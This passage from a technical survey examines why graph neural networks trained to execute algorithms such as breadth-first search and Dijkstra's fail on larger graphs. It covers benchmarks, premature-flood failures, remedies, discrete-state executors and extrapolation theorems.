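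Graph accuracy can also be too strict. In breadth-first search, some of the 18 pointers per graph counted as wrong may point to valid parents that the tie-breaking rule excludes.

Someone who wants a single route needs to know the share of paths on which every pointer is correct, which Minder and colleagues don't report. If errors were independent, a node accuracy of 92.2% would make a ten-hop path fully correct about 44% of the time.

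### Networks designed for long paths

Some recurrent networks have done much better on other tasks. *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes designs that learn from small graphs and run on large ones. According to Minder and colleagues, these designs scale to 1,000 times the training size. They extend ordinary message passing with a gate that controls how much of its old state each node keeps. In the SALSA-CLRS version, the processor also receives the encoded input at every step, so a long run can't erase it.

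SALSA-CLRS tested the same design alongside two other networks, and it did not generalize to graphs anywhere near a thousand times larger than those it was trained on. It was the best of the three at breadth-first search on large Delaunay graphs, with a node accuracy of 55.6% at 1,600 nodes. On Dijkstra's algorithm it averaged 60.6% on Erdős–Rényi graphs of that size, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points between runs, so some training runs produced much more accurate networks than others.

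How far a network can extrapolate depends heavily on the task. Marking each node as an even or odd number of hops from the source takes one bit per node on a graph of any size. Dijkstra's algorithm needs real-valued distances that grow with the path, and it has to compare distances that can be nearly equal. There is little theory to predict which tasks will extend to larger graphs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Nerem, Stoll and colleagues) describes existing work as either largely empirical or concerned only with what a network can express.

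*Flood and Echo Net* (Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) changes the order in which messages travel. Ordinarily, all nodes send messages in every round. In this network, a round starts at one origin node. A wave of messages spreads outward through the whole graph (the flood), then a second wave returns to the origin (the echo). On the five-node graph with S as the origin, the flood reaches A and B first, then C, then D. The echo goes from D to C, then to A and B, then to S.

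One such round covers the whole graph whatever its depth, so the number of small steps in a round depends on the graph. It also needs fewer messages than ordinary message passing. On a chain of 1,000 nodes with the origin at one end, a flood and an echo take about 2,000 messages. Ordinary message passing needs 999 rounds to carry information from one end to the other and sends about 2,000 messages in each, about two million in total. A later workshop paper by Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, *Rethinking Message Passing for Algorithmic Alignment* (2024), reports that this order of execution improved generalisation to larger graphs on a variety of synthetic tasks. Small errors can still build up along a long path.

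### GraphBench

Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, test standard graph networks and transformers on seven tasks, with training graphs of 16 nodes and test graphs of 128. Each task has a million training graphs. Besides minimum spanning trees, the tasks are:

- topological sorting, which orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward
- bridges, the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph
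- maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network with limited capacities
- maximum clique, the largest set of nodes that are all linked to one another
- Steiner trees, the cheapest trees that connect a chosen set of nodes
- bipartite matching, which pairs up nodes from two groups

Maximum clique and Steiner trees are NP-hard, a class of problem that CLRS left out.

The three difficulty levels use different mixes of graph families. The easy level uses three families for training and six for testing. The medium level uses only Erdős–Rényi graphs for training and all six families for testing. The hard level also uses only Erdős–Rényi graphs for training, but tests on the other five families. The table gives the best result from five baselines in each case. The last two rows are mean absolute errors, and the rest are F1 scores.

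| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 98.3% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.5% |
| Bipartite matching | 79.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Steiner tree | 70.7% | 64.6% | 69.3% |
| Maximum clique | 54.1% | 51.9% | 53.9% |
| Topological sorting (error) | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| Maximum flow (error) | 3.00 | 6.38 | 6.48 |

The medium and hard tests are nearly the same, because only a sixth of the medium test graphs come from the training family. Stoll and colleagues had expected larger differences between the levels. The validation graphs also have 128 nodes and come from the same families as the test graphs. This makes it easier to pick a network that works at that size than it is with CLRS, whose validation graphs have 16 nodes.

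These scores count nodes or edges, so the objection to node accuracy also applies to them. A spanning tree on 128 nodes has 127 edges. If a network selects 127 edges, an F1 score of 85.5% means that about 18 of them are wrong.

Stoll and colleagues also ran networks from the medium level on graphs of up to 512 nodes, and some scores rose. From 128 to 512 nodes, GIN's F1 score rose from 61.0% to 88.2% on minimum spanning trees but fell from 35.0% to 26.7% on maximum cliques. The transformer's score on matching dropped from 70.1% to 57.7% at 384 nodes, the largest size at which they could compute the test data in time. They caution that the improvements may come from changes in average degree and connectivity, because they kept the generators' settings fixed as the graphs grew.

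## Why learned solvers fail on larger graphs and how to detect it

A learned solver can fail on a larger graph because node degrees are higher, paths are longer, the algorithm needs more steps, or the solver learned a shortcut that happened to work on small graphs. An accuracy score shows only the combined effect of these causes.

In many cases, the right parameters exist but training doesn't find them. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) calculated a graph attention network's parameters from an algorithm instead of training them, so the network computes the algorithm exactly. For Bellman-Ford, they first changed the network's design so that edge weights could enter the nodes' vectors.

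### Neighbourhoods missing from the training graphs

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) studies how a node's surroundings change as graphs grow, and describes those surroundings with d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its input. Its d-pattern combines its (d − 1)-pattern with how many of its neighbours have each (d − 1)-pattern. If all nodes have the same input, the 1-pattern is just the degree. In the five-node graph, ignoring the weights and the source, A and B each have one neighbour of degree 2 and two of degree 3, so their 2-patterns are the same. A network with two rounds of message passing must therefore give them the same output. C has a neighbour of degree 1, so its output can differ.

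Yehudai and colleagues proved that a network with two extra layers can produce any chosen output for each pattern in a finite set, independently of the others. Correct outputs on small graphs therefore don't guarantee correct outputs for patterns that occur only in large ones. If every large graph contains at least one new pattern, then for any task that a d-layer network can solve, some network with at most d + 3 layers is perfect on the small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on the large ones.

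For example, a network can count edges by adding up the degrees and halving the result, which gives (2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 6 for the five-node graph. Another network could do the same for nodes with up to 15 neighbours but return nonsense for nodes with more. Both networks would give the same output on every graph of 16 nodes, because no node in such a graph has more than 15 neighbours.

The theorem doesn't prove that training will produce such a network, so Yehudai and colleagues tested this separately. They labelled graphs with a network whose parameters were random and fixed, then trained a second network of the same type to reproduce the labels. This ensured that some set of parameters would give the right labels on graphs of every size. They trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3. When the probability stayed at 0.3, the error grew with the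 size of the test graphs. It grew much less when they lowered the probability to keep the average degree constant. On graphs of 100 nodes, the error was smallest at a probability of 0.15, which gives roughly the same average degree as in training.

These networks had only one to three layers, but an executor may run for more steps than the graph has nodes, so a node's surroundings often include the whole graph. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) points out that analyzing local patterns then gives no useful information.

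### More nodes or more neighbours

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the effects of graph size and degree separately, using random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours (the degree). One test used graphs with 32 nodes instead of the 16 in training, but kept the degree the same. Another changed the degree and kept the number of nodes the same. They trained an ordinary message-passing network without hints.

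| Algorithm | More nodes: node accuracy | More nodes: graph accuracy | New degree: node accuracy | New degree: graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 83.0% |
| Depth-first search | 81.8% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| Prim | 95.3% | 53.2% | 85.7% | 4.5% |
| Kruskal | 61.7% | 0% | 51.7% | 0% |

The drop in performance comes mostly from the extra nodes for depth-first search and mostly from the new degree for Prim's algorithm. Breadth-first search still performs well under both changes, but random graphs of this size and degree are only a few hops deep, so this result is little evidence of how it would perform on long runs.

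The position values, which CLRS spaces evenly between 0 and 1, can also cause a distribution shift. A network that carried out depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed when Mahdavi and colleagues gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The graph was the same size as before, but its positions now lay between 0 and 0.25. Training with random positions, as Ibarz and colleagues also did, raised the depth-first search score at 64 nodes only from 25.4% to 31.7%, so most of the failure at that size must have other causes.

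### Long distances and unstable answers

Longer paths can take Bellman-Ford's distances outside the training range. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković examined this in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, using a simplified message-passing network with the maximum as its only nonlinear operation. Halving the edge probability of the test graphs from 0.5 to 0.25 lengthened shortest paths and reduced accuracy from 93% to 87%. Scaling down the edge weights restored accuracy without changing the nodes' degree, so the lower degree was not the cause of the drop. Whenever the network predicted a distance above 1.5, the pointer was wrong.

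Nearly all the pointers that the same network got wrong at the end had also been right at an earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had the right pointer. In one ten-node graph, every pointer was correct until the last step, when three became wrong. For each of the three, the old and new paths had similar predicted lengths, such as 1.69 and 1.6. Running the network for more steps than Bellman-Ford needs also lowered accuracy.

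Mirjanić and colleagues suspect that the maximum makes close comparisons hard to learn, because training adjusts only the message that won. They replaced it with a weighted sum:

$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{m_{ji}/T}}{\sum_k e^{m_{ki}/T}}\, m_{ji}$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is one component of the message from node $j$ to node $i$, and $T$ is a temperature, set to 0.01 on CLRS. With two messages at that temperature, the smaller one still gets a weight of 27% if it is 0.01 below the larger, but only about 0.01% if it is 0.09 below. The change raised accuracy on the sparser graphs to 96.5%.

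The first remedy doesn't help in general. When added to the triples network of Ibarz and colleagues, it improved results on 15 of the 30 CLRS algorithms, no more than expected by chance. A second remedy, shrinking the hidden state by 10% at every step to keep it in range, improved results on only 10. The triples network also handled long distances without either change, so this failure depends on the network's design.

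### Shortcuts that fit small graphs

Some training sets contain only graphs on which two different algorithms give the same output. For example, Mahdavi and colleagues note that breadth-first and depth-first search return the same pointers on a tree. A test set can have the same weakness. The best network in their study scored 98% at finding bridges, the edges whose removal disconnects a graph, on the 64-node CLRS test graphs. But most bridges in those graphs were in chains of nodes attached to a single connected cluster.

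They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each graph with two clusters. In the first graph of a pair, a single edge joined the clusters, making it a bridge. The second graph had another edge between the clusters, so the original edge was no longer a bridge. The network was right about the original edge in both graphs for only seven pairs, or 0.7%, while random guessing would succeed on 25%. A network that gave the same answer for both graphs of every pair would score zero, so a score below chance doesn't mean that the network was systematically giving the opposite of the right answer.

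A second example is insertion sort, this time in a network trained with hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran the standard CLRS network on 64 lists of 16 numbers and applied its output decoder after every step instead of only at the end.

| After step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the decoder already returned sorted | 5 | 13 | 32 | 52 | – | – |
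| Lists insertion sort had finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 64 |

Half the lists were ready at step 4, ten steps before insertion sort finished any of them, but the network's hint predictions remained poor. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this "rush-to-output" behaviour. They caution that the decoder isn't normally used at these steps, and that an early answer isn't enough to tell how the network reached it. The network might even be using a sound parallel method. Their loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth as many as in the original CLRS experiments, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions.

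### Premature floods in breadth-first search

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi showed in October 2026 that a network can learn every hint and still fail on larger graphs. They trained networks to carry out breadth-first search on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, drawn from the SALSA-CLRS training distribution. On a large graph, some of the networks ran the search exactly for a number of steps and then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

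Their main network carries two things from step to step for each node $i$: a hidden state $h_i$ and a bit $f_i$ that records whether the search has reached the node. Each step computes

$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}(m_i, h_i), \qquad f_i \leftarrow \max\big(f_i,\ \mathbb{1}[r(h_i) > 0]\big)$$

The GRU is a small gated network that mixes the old state with the message $m_i$, and $r$ is a linear readout. The message includes averages of the neighbours' states and bits, as well as the node's degree divided by eight, which breadth-first search doesn't need. The update takes a maximum, so a bit that becomes 1 too early can never return to 0.

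The network was trained 23 times with different seeds, which set its random starting parameters and the order of its training data. The graphs added for testing were mazes, which are sparse and very deep, and chains of cliques, which are both deep and dense. Each clique is a group of 16 fully connected nodes, and two random edges join it to the next.

| | Training graphs | Chains of 64 cliques | Largest mazes |
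|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in hops | 99% at most 5, none above 8 | 77 on average | 403 on average |
| Degree input | 99% at most 1.38, maximum 1.88 | 1.88 to 2.25 | 0.25 on average |

All 23 runs solved every larger maze. On the chains, 17 runs were perfect and 6 flooded. Those six were correct up to 5 to 25 hops from the source, depending on the run, and then marked 22% to 92% of all nodes too early. Yet all six reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

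Training couldn't rule out the flood because the training graphs contain almost no examples that would have exposed it. Only 156 of their 61,200 nodes are more than five hops from the source, so a network that marks every node as reached after step five matches nearly every later hint. Nodes with many neighbours are also rare and occur only in shallow graphs.

### Resetting the state and fixing the input

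Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi located the fault by changing one thing at a time in the trained networks. First, they reset the hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the record of reached nodes. Five of the six failing runs then became perfect on the chains, so the flood builds up in the hidden state. The sixth flooded by step five, too early for resets at this interval to prevent it.

Next, they replaced every node's degree input with a typical value, either 1.0 or 0.5. All six failing runs became exact on all 21 test sets, and none of the healthy runs got worse. In the reverse experiment, they set the input to 1.9 on the mazes, and all six failing runs flooded there too, marking at least 90% of the nodes too early. The same six runs were exact on chains of smaller cliques 68 and 83 hops deep, so depth alone doesn't cause the flooding.

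One possible explanation is that the hidden state counts steps and triggers the flood at a fixed number. A test of this ran the networks with a typical degree input for a while before switching to the true, higher one. One run normally flooded at step 16. After 32 steps with the typical input, a counter would flood at step 33, while a state that moved only under the higher input would flood at step 48. The run flooded at step 40, between the two predictions. Under a rule set in advance, three of the six runs behaved as if only the higher input moved the state, three were in between, and none behaved like a counter.

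They also looked at nodes that the search hadn't yet influenced. Such a node should stay unreached no matter how many steps pass. Under a high-degree input, its readout rose steadily until it crossed the threshold, while under a typical input it rose at most a fifth as fast. Yehudai and colleagues had shown that a network can be perfect on small graphs and fail on unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Here the error also takes time to develop, so the search on a large but shallow test graph may end before the error appears.

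High node degree can lower accuracy on shallow graphs too. On random graphs with 800 nodes and a depth of about four hops, average node accuracy was 58%, and fixing the degree input raised it to 100%.

### Sums and the benchmark's own networks

Removing the degree input isn't enough if another quantity grows with the neighbourhood. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree input and replaced the averages over neighbours with sums, 15 of 23 runs failed on the chains. None failed when they removed the input but kept the averages. The sum at each node in a chain covers 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 in training.

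Among the networks that sum over neighbours, some flooded and others stalled, marking nodes late or never. Rescaling each sum to the size it would have with five neighbours repaired 17 of the 25 networks that had failed under two training methods. The other eight still failed, so the size of the sums is only part of the explanation.

The networks that come with SALSA-CLRS have no degree input and use a maximum, so neither explanation applies to them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the three designs with the benchmark's own code and kept the runs whose timing was at least 99% correct on small graphs. On chains of 64 cliques, 3 of 7 GIN runs flooded, as did 1 of 10 runs of the network based on *Pointer Graph Networks* and none of 8 runs of the recurrent design. The four runs started flooding around steps 18, 28, 39 and 94, and each started at nearly the same step on sparse and dense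 graphs.

The run that flooded at step 18 flooded in 199 of the first 200 Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes. Those graphs are the benchmark's deepest, and they form its only test set in which every search lasts beyond step 18. The other three runs would probably show no visible flood anywhere in the benchmark.

But floods don't explain the benchmark's low scores on large Delaunay graphs, because the other 24 runs didn't flood there. On the clique chains, most runs marked nodes at the right time, but the three designs predicted only 21%, 34% and 48% of the pointers correctly on average. Always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour would get 19% right. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi didn't investigate why so many pointers were wrong.

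### Which remedies work

Ordinary training traces each error back through all earlier steps, so it can shape the hidden state at one step to reduce an error several steps later. When the state is detached, the network still carries it forward, but training adjusts each step only for that step's own hint. The table shows how many of 23 runs failed on the deep clique chains with each method.

| Version of the network | Ordinary training | State detached |
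|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| No degree input | 0 | 0 |
| 200 dense graphs added to training | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 sparse grids added to training | 1 | 0 |
| Sums, no degree input | 15 | 10 |
| Residual update | 23 | 23 |
| Residual update, no degree input | 8 | 4 |

The 200 dense graphs, which were chains of eight cliques, also made every run exact on the shallow, dense random graphs. Adding 2,000 shorter chains, no deeper than the existing training graphs, worked almost as well, with one run getting one graph wrong. With the sparse grids, which were up to 26 hops deep, accuracy on dense random graphs remained below 55%. The training set evidently lacked density more than anything else.

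Detaching the state is less dependable. It prevented the flood in the original network, but those runs still flooded once the degree input was high enough, at 2.2 or more in the three examined. It didn't clearly help with sums, and it failed completely with the residual update, which adds the message to the old state instead of using a GRU. Removing the hidden state, much as in ForgetNet, prevented floods on the chains but left accuracy at 69% on the dense 800-node graphs.

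Two published methods for running networks longer than in training also didn't eliminate all the floods. Training from randomly chosen intermediate steps left 5 of 23, and starting from random hidden states left 1. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi didn't test the Hint-ReLIC method of Bevilacqua and colleagues, which trains a network to ignore irrelevant parts of its input and might suit this problem.

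The comparison between 6 floods and 0 is also statistically weak. If the two training methods were equally prone to floods, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. Correcting for the paper's eight main comparisons raises this to 16%. Only two findings remain significant after that correction: sums fail more often than averages, and detaching the state improves accuracy on the 800-node random graphs. The results for repairing trained networks don't depend on these tests, because each network is compared with itself before and after the repair.

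Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested only breadth-first search, and mostly used one kind of network with a fixed amount of training. Failure rates may be quite different for Dijkstra's algorithm or Bellman-Ford. The two researchers also didn't identify what moves inside the hidden state, or why the benchmark's networks flood at a fixed step.

### A test procedure

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend first comparing the range of every input and every aggregate in training with its range on the larger graphs, which needs no test run. The 99th percentile shows what training covered better than the maximum, which is misleading on its own because only one of their 61,200 training nodes had the highest degree input. If a quantity leaves the training range, fixing it at a typical value and running the network again shows whether it matters. For shortest paths, scaling down all the edge weights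 is another way to test this.

The test graphs should vary depth and density separately as well as together. Mazes are deep and sparse, random graphs with many edges are shallow and dense, and chains of cliques are deep and dense. All three are easy to generate at any size, and the classical algorithm gives the correct answers. Detecting shortcuts requires graphs designed to expose them, such as Mahdavi and colleagues' pairs, in which one added edge changes the answer.

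Scoring should cover every step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi use an exact-timing radius, which is the largest distance r such that at least 95% of the nodes at every distance up to r from the source are marked at the right step. In the five-node graph, a network that marked D in round two instead of round three would have a radius of 2, but its final set of reached nodes would still be complete. D's pointer would probably be right too, because C is D's only neighbour. On Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's mazes, always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour gets more than half the pointers right, so node accuracy should be compared with a simple baseline like this one. Running the network for extra steps also shows whether a correct answer stays correct.

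Finally, the whole test has to be repeated with different seeds. Mahdavi and colleagues trained networks to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. All reached 99.5% at the training size, but on larger inputs some scored around 60% and others around 80%. If 6 in 23 runs fail, ten runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and if one in seven fails, twenty runs are needed. Even 23 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

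## Discrete states and proofs of exact execution

A premature flood builds up in a hidden state that drifts, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova designed an executor whose state can't drift, described in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. They had earlier questioned whether executors need hints, but this one depends on hints. It scored 100% on all six SALSA-CLRS algorithms, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

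In this network, each node and each edge is in one of a small, fixed set of states. Breadth-first search needs two node states, discovered and not discovered, and two edge states, pointer and not a pointer. After every step, the processor scores the possible states and keeps only the highest-scoring one, so small errors disappear instead of adding up. Because a hard choice would block the gradients, training uses a soft choice with a temperature that falls from 3.0 to 0.01, where it is almost a hard choice.

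The network also uses hard attention, in which each attention head passes on the message of exactly one neighbour. In ordinary attention, the weight of the one neighbour that matters tends to shrink as the number of neighbours grows. With hard attention, a node's next state depends only on its current state and on messages from a finite list, however many neighbours it has.

Distances and edge weights can't be reduced to a few states without losing the information that a shortest-path algorithm needs. The network keeps them in a separate channel as ordinary numbers, and they never enter the nodes' vectors. They matter only when a node chooses a neighbour. The node ranks its neighbours by their states and uses the numbers to break ties. The states in turn determine which of three fixed operations change the numbers:

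$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{inc}(x_i) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i)\, s_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji}$$

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow \mathrm{inc}(e_{ij}) + \mathrm{keep}(e_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \mathrm{push}(x_i)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the number at node $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the number on the edge from $i$ to $j$, and $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are their states. The learned functions inc, keep and push output only 0 or 1 and determine whether a number goes up by 1, stays, or moves along an edge. The network learns when to add two numbers, but the addition itself is ordinary computer arithmetic.

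### One step of Dijkstra's algorithm

These operations are enough to run Dijkstra's algorithm. In the five-node graph, just after the algorithm has settled S, A has distance 4 and B has distance 1. Every undirected edge counts as two directed edges, each with its own number. The processor could carry out the next step over a few rounds, as follows.

The network first has to find the closest node in the queue. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova add a virtual node linked to every other node, which can make this comparison across the whole graph. It gives priority to nodes whose state is "in the queue", and selects B over A because B's distance of 1 is less than A's distance of 4. B's state changes to "current", which triggers a push that adds B's distance to the number on each edge leaving B. A then selects among its incoming edges.

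| Edge into A | State of the sender | Number before the push | Number after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| From S | Settled | 4 | 4 |
| From B | Current | 2 | 3 |
| From C | Not reached | 1 | 1 |

The edge from C has the smallest number, but that number is only an edge weight because C has no distance yet. The selection at node A compares states before numbers, so it rules out C and picks B over S because 3 is less than 4. The edge from B becomes A's pointer, and its number, 3, replaces A's old distance of 4. In the same way, C gets a distance of 6 and a pointer to B. Both results match the algorithm's trace.

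Training penalises only errors in the hints and the output, so the network has to learn from those errors which neighbour to select and which operation to use.

### Perfect scores and how to check them

The table shows the results for Dijkstra's algorithm on the SALSA-CLRS random graphs. All the networks trained with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, and the scores are averages over five runs. The first two rows show networks from the original benchmark.

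| Network and measure | 16 | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, nodes | 95.2% | 62.4% | 53.3% | 40.4% | 36.9% |
| Processor from *Pointer Graph Networks*, nodes | 99.3% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Discrete network, nodes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discrete network, graphs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap is even larger for depth-first search. At 1,600 nodes, the better of the two older networks got 23.1% of the pointers right, while the discrete network got all of them right. A single discrete network that learned all six algorithms together also made no errors. Training for one algorithm took only 1,000 steps and less than an hour on one GPU.

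A perfect test score doesn't rule out rare failures, but a finite set of states makes a stronger check possible. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* illustrates this with breadth-first search, where three conditions must be verified. First, an undiscovered node must always give more attention to a discovered neighbour than to an undiscovered one. Second, the network must produce the right new state for every combination of a node's own state and the message it receives, and with two node states there are only a handful of these. Third, when neighbours tie, having the best number must always raise a neighbour's attention score.

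If every possible transition is correct and the run starts in a correct state, then all later states are correct too, on a graph of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova verified the transitions of their trained networks by hand, so the guarantee applies only to those networks. They found training robust to changes in the settings, but they can't promise that every training run will produce a correct network. Rounding errors still affect long sums of weights, as they do in the classical algorithm.

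### What the designers built in

Much of the algorithm is built into the design. The hints define the states, so someone has to know the algorithm and write down everything it stores. The designers also supplied the comparison of numbers, the three operations and the virtual node, and they took the number of steps from the real algorithm. The network has to learn the state transitions and when to use each operation. That is more than Yan and colleagues' networks had to learn, which was small operations inside a hand-written program, but much less than the 2019 executor had to learn.

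Discrete states are nevertheless essential to the result. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed only the rounding to states, the network did no better than the older networks on any task. Rounding also makes teacher forcing harmless, since every step can be exact.

In its current form, the network can't express some CLRS algorithms, because each node receives a message from only one neighbour at a time and so can't average over all its neighbours in one step.

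Training without hints failed even for breadth-first search. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova varied the number of states, the training sizes and the temperature schedule, but no network reached a perfect validation score. The best networks had learned a shortcut in which they used their $k$ node states to number the layers around the source, and most of their correct pointers were in the first $k$ layers. With enough states, such a network could be perfect on small graphs but would still fail on deeper ones. They therefore recommend using as few states as possible. A network with only two node states and two edge states has too few to count layers, so a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs would imply that it works at every size.

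### Three kinds of theorem

Checking transitions works only after training, and only for a network with few states. Several theorems offer guarantees in advance, but they differ in how much they promise:

- A representation theorem shows that some choice of parameters makes a network carry out the algorithm.
- A loss theorem shows that any parameters with a sufficiently low training loss do so.
- A training theorem shows that gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, will find such parameters.

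A representation theorem shows that parameters exist with which a network executes an algorithm, but training might never find them. Saldyt and Kambhampati, for example, calculated such parameters for an attention network from the algorithm itself. A loss theorem lets a user recognise success after training, but doesn't guarantee it. Only a training theorem covers the whole process, and the existing ones assume a kind of training that nobody uses in practice.

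### Straight lines outside the training range

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu and colleagues proved theorems about training an idealised network that has infinitely many hidden units and learns in infinitely small steps. Its predictions after training follow a known formula, called the neural tangent kernel, so one can calculate what the network does far from its training data.

They showed that a two-layer ReLU network $f$ becomes linear along every direction $v$ from the origin:

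$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $\beta_v$ is a constant slope, and the difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions were almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

If the minimum is built into the network, the message function for Bellman-Ford is linear, but the network still has to learn the right slopes. Xu and colleagues proved that it does, given enough examples, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Distances and weights are never negative, so shortest-path data cover only a quarter of the plane of possible inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply as it stands, though the missing directions may do little harm, since larger graphs don't have negative distances either.

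In a graph network, the message function gets no labels of its own and learns only from errors in the final output. Xu and colleagues' proof for finding the highest degree in a graph accounts for this, but it requires varied training graphs, and its condition fails if the graphs are all cycles or all ladders. They have no such proof for shortest paths, though in their experiments networks trained on graphs of medium density extrapolated best. The theory doesn't cover Dijkstra's algorithm either.

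### Dijkstra's algorithm in a looped transformer

*Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) proves that a transformer can execute Dijkstra's algorithm by specifying the parameters of one that does. The transformer has 17 layers and three attention heads, and it feeds its output back through the same layers until a stop bit is set to 1. Its working memory is a table with one row per node, plus a row for shared variables such as the current node. One attention head reads edge weights directly from the graph's adjacency matrix, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the graph.

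Each line of the algorithm becomes a few layers. To test whether one number $c$ is less than another number $d$, for example, the network computes

$$[c < d] \approx \frac{\phi(d-c) - \phi(d-c-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU function and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, comparing 3 with 4 gives (1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 1, which means yes. Comparing 3 with 3.04 gives 0.4, which is neither yes nor no. The simulation therefore fails if two paths are too close in length. It also fails if a distance exceeds a fixed maximum, or if the graph has more nodes than the computer's precision can tell apart. Within these limits, it works on any graph.

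The network runs the algorithm slowly because each search for the closest unsettled node takes a number of passes proportional to the number of nodes, $n$. A whole run therefore takes on the order of $n^2$ passes through the 17 layers, or about 2.6 million for 1,600 nodes.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis explain why training is unlikely to find these parameters. The result of a comparison jumps from no to yes at a single point, and a network can approximate the jump only with a very steep slope. The right parameters then lie in a narrow valley of the loss, which gets narrower as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The discrete network avoids this problem because its comparisons of numbers are built in.

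Other representation theorems are more general. *Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2026) proves that graph networks can express every graph algorithm on connected graphs if they repeat the same layer and start from random node values. Polynomial-time algorithms still run in polynomial time in the network. These theorems don't involve training, so ordinary training doesn't violate their assumptions.

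### When a low loss guarantees Bellman-Ford

The first loss theorem for shortest paths comes from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, which the learning-theory conference COLT published in 2026. Robert Nerem and three co-authors study message-passing networks with a minimum as the aggregator:

$$h_v \leftarrow f_{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv}),\; h_v\Big)$$

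Both $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are ordinary ReLU networks, and $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself. The task is to carry out $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford, which finds the shortest paths of at most $K$ hops. The networks predict distances, not predecessor pointers.

A version with five parameters shows how a few small graphs can determine an algorithm. This network multiplies each neighbour's distance by $a$ and the edge weight by $b$, adds a constant $c$, takes the minimum over all neighbours, multiplies the result by $g$ and adds another constant $e$. It carries out a Bellman-Ford step exactly if $ga = 1$, $gb = 1$ and $gc + e = 0$. For instance, it can halve everything before the minimum and double it afterwards. Eight paths of one or two edges are enough to enforce these three conditions, and a network that is nearly right on all eight is nearly right on every graph.

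A realistic network has thousands of parameters, and many settings could fit the same small graphs but behave differently on large ones. Nerem and the co-authors exclude those settings with a penalty on the number of parameters that aren't zero. The loss is

$$L = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta\, \lVert \theta \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert \theta \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero parameters and $\eta$ is the price of each one. The training graphs are mostly paths of $K+1$ edges, nearly all with weight 0.

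The theorem applies to a network with $L$ rounds of message passing, where $L$ is at least $K$, and with $m$ layers in each of its ReLU networks. Let $M$ be the total number of nodes that the source can reach in the training graphs. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, and if

$$\epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}$$

then every $K$-step distance on every graph is correct to within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$. For two steps, two rounds and two-layer networks, the sum in brackets is 10. If the training graphs have 50 reachable nodes, $\eta$ must be below 0.001, and a loss within 0.0002 of the optimum guarantees distances to within 1%.

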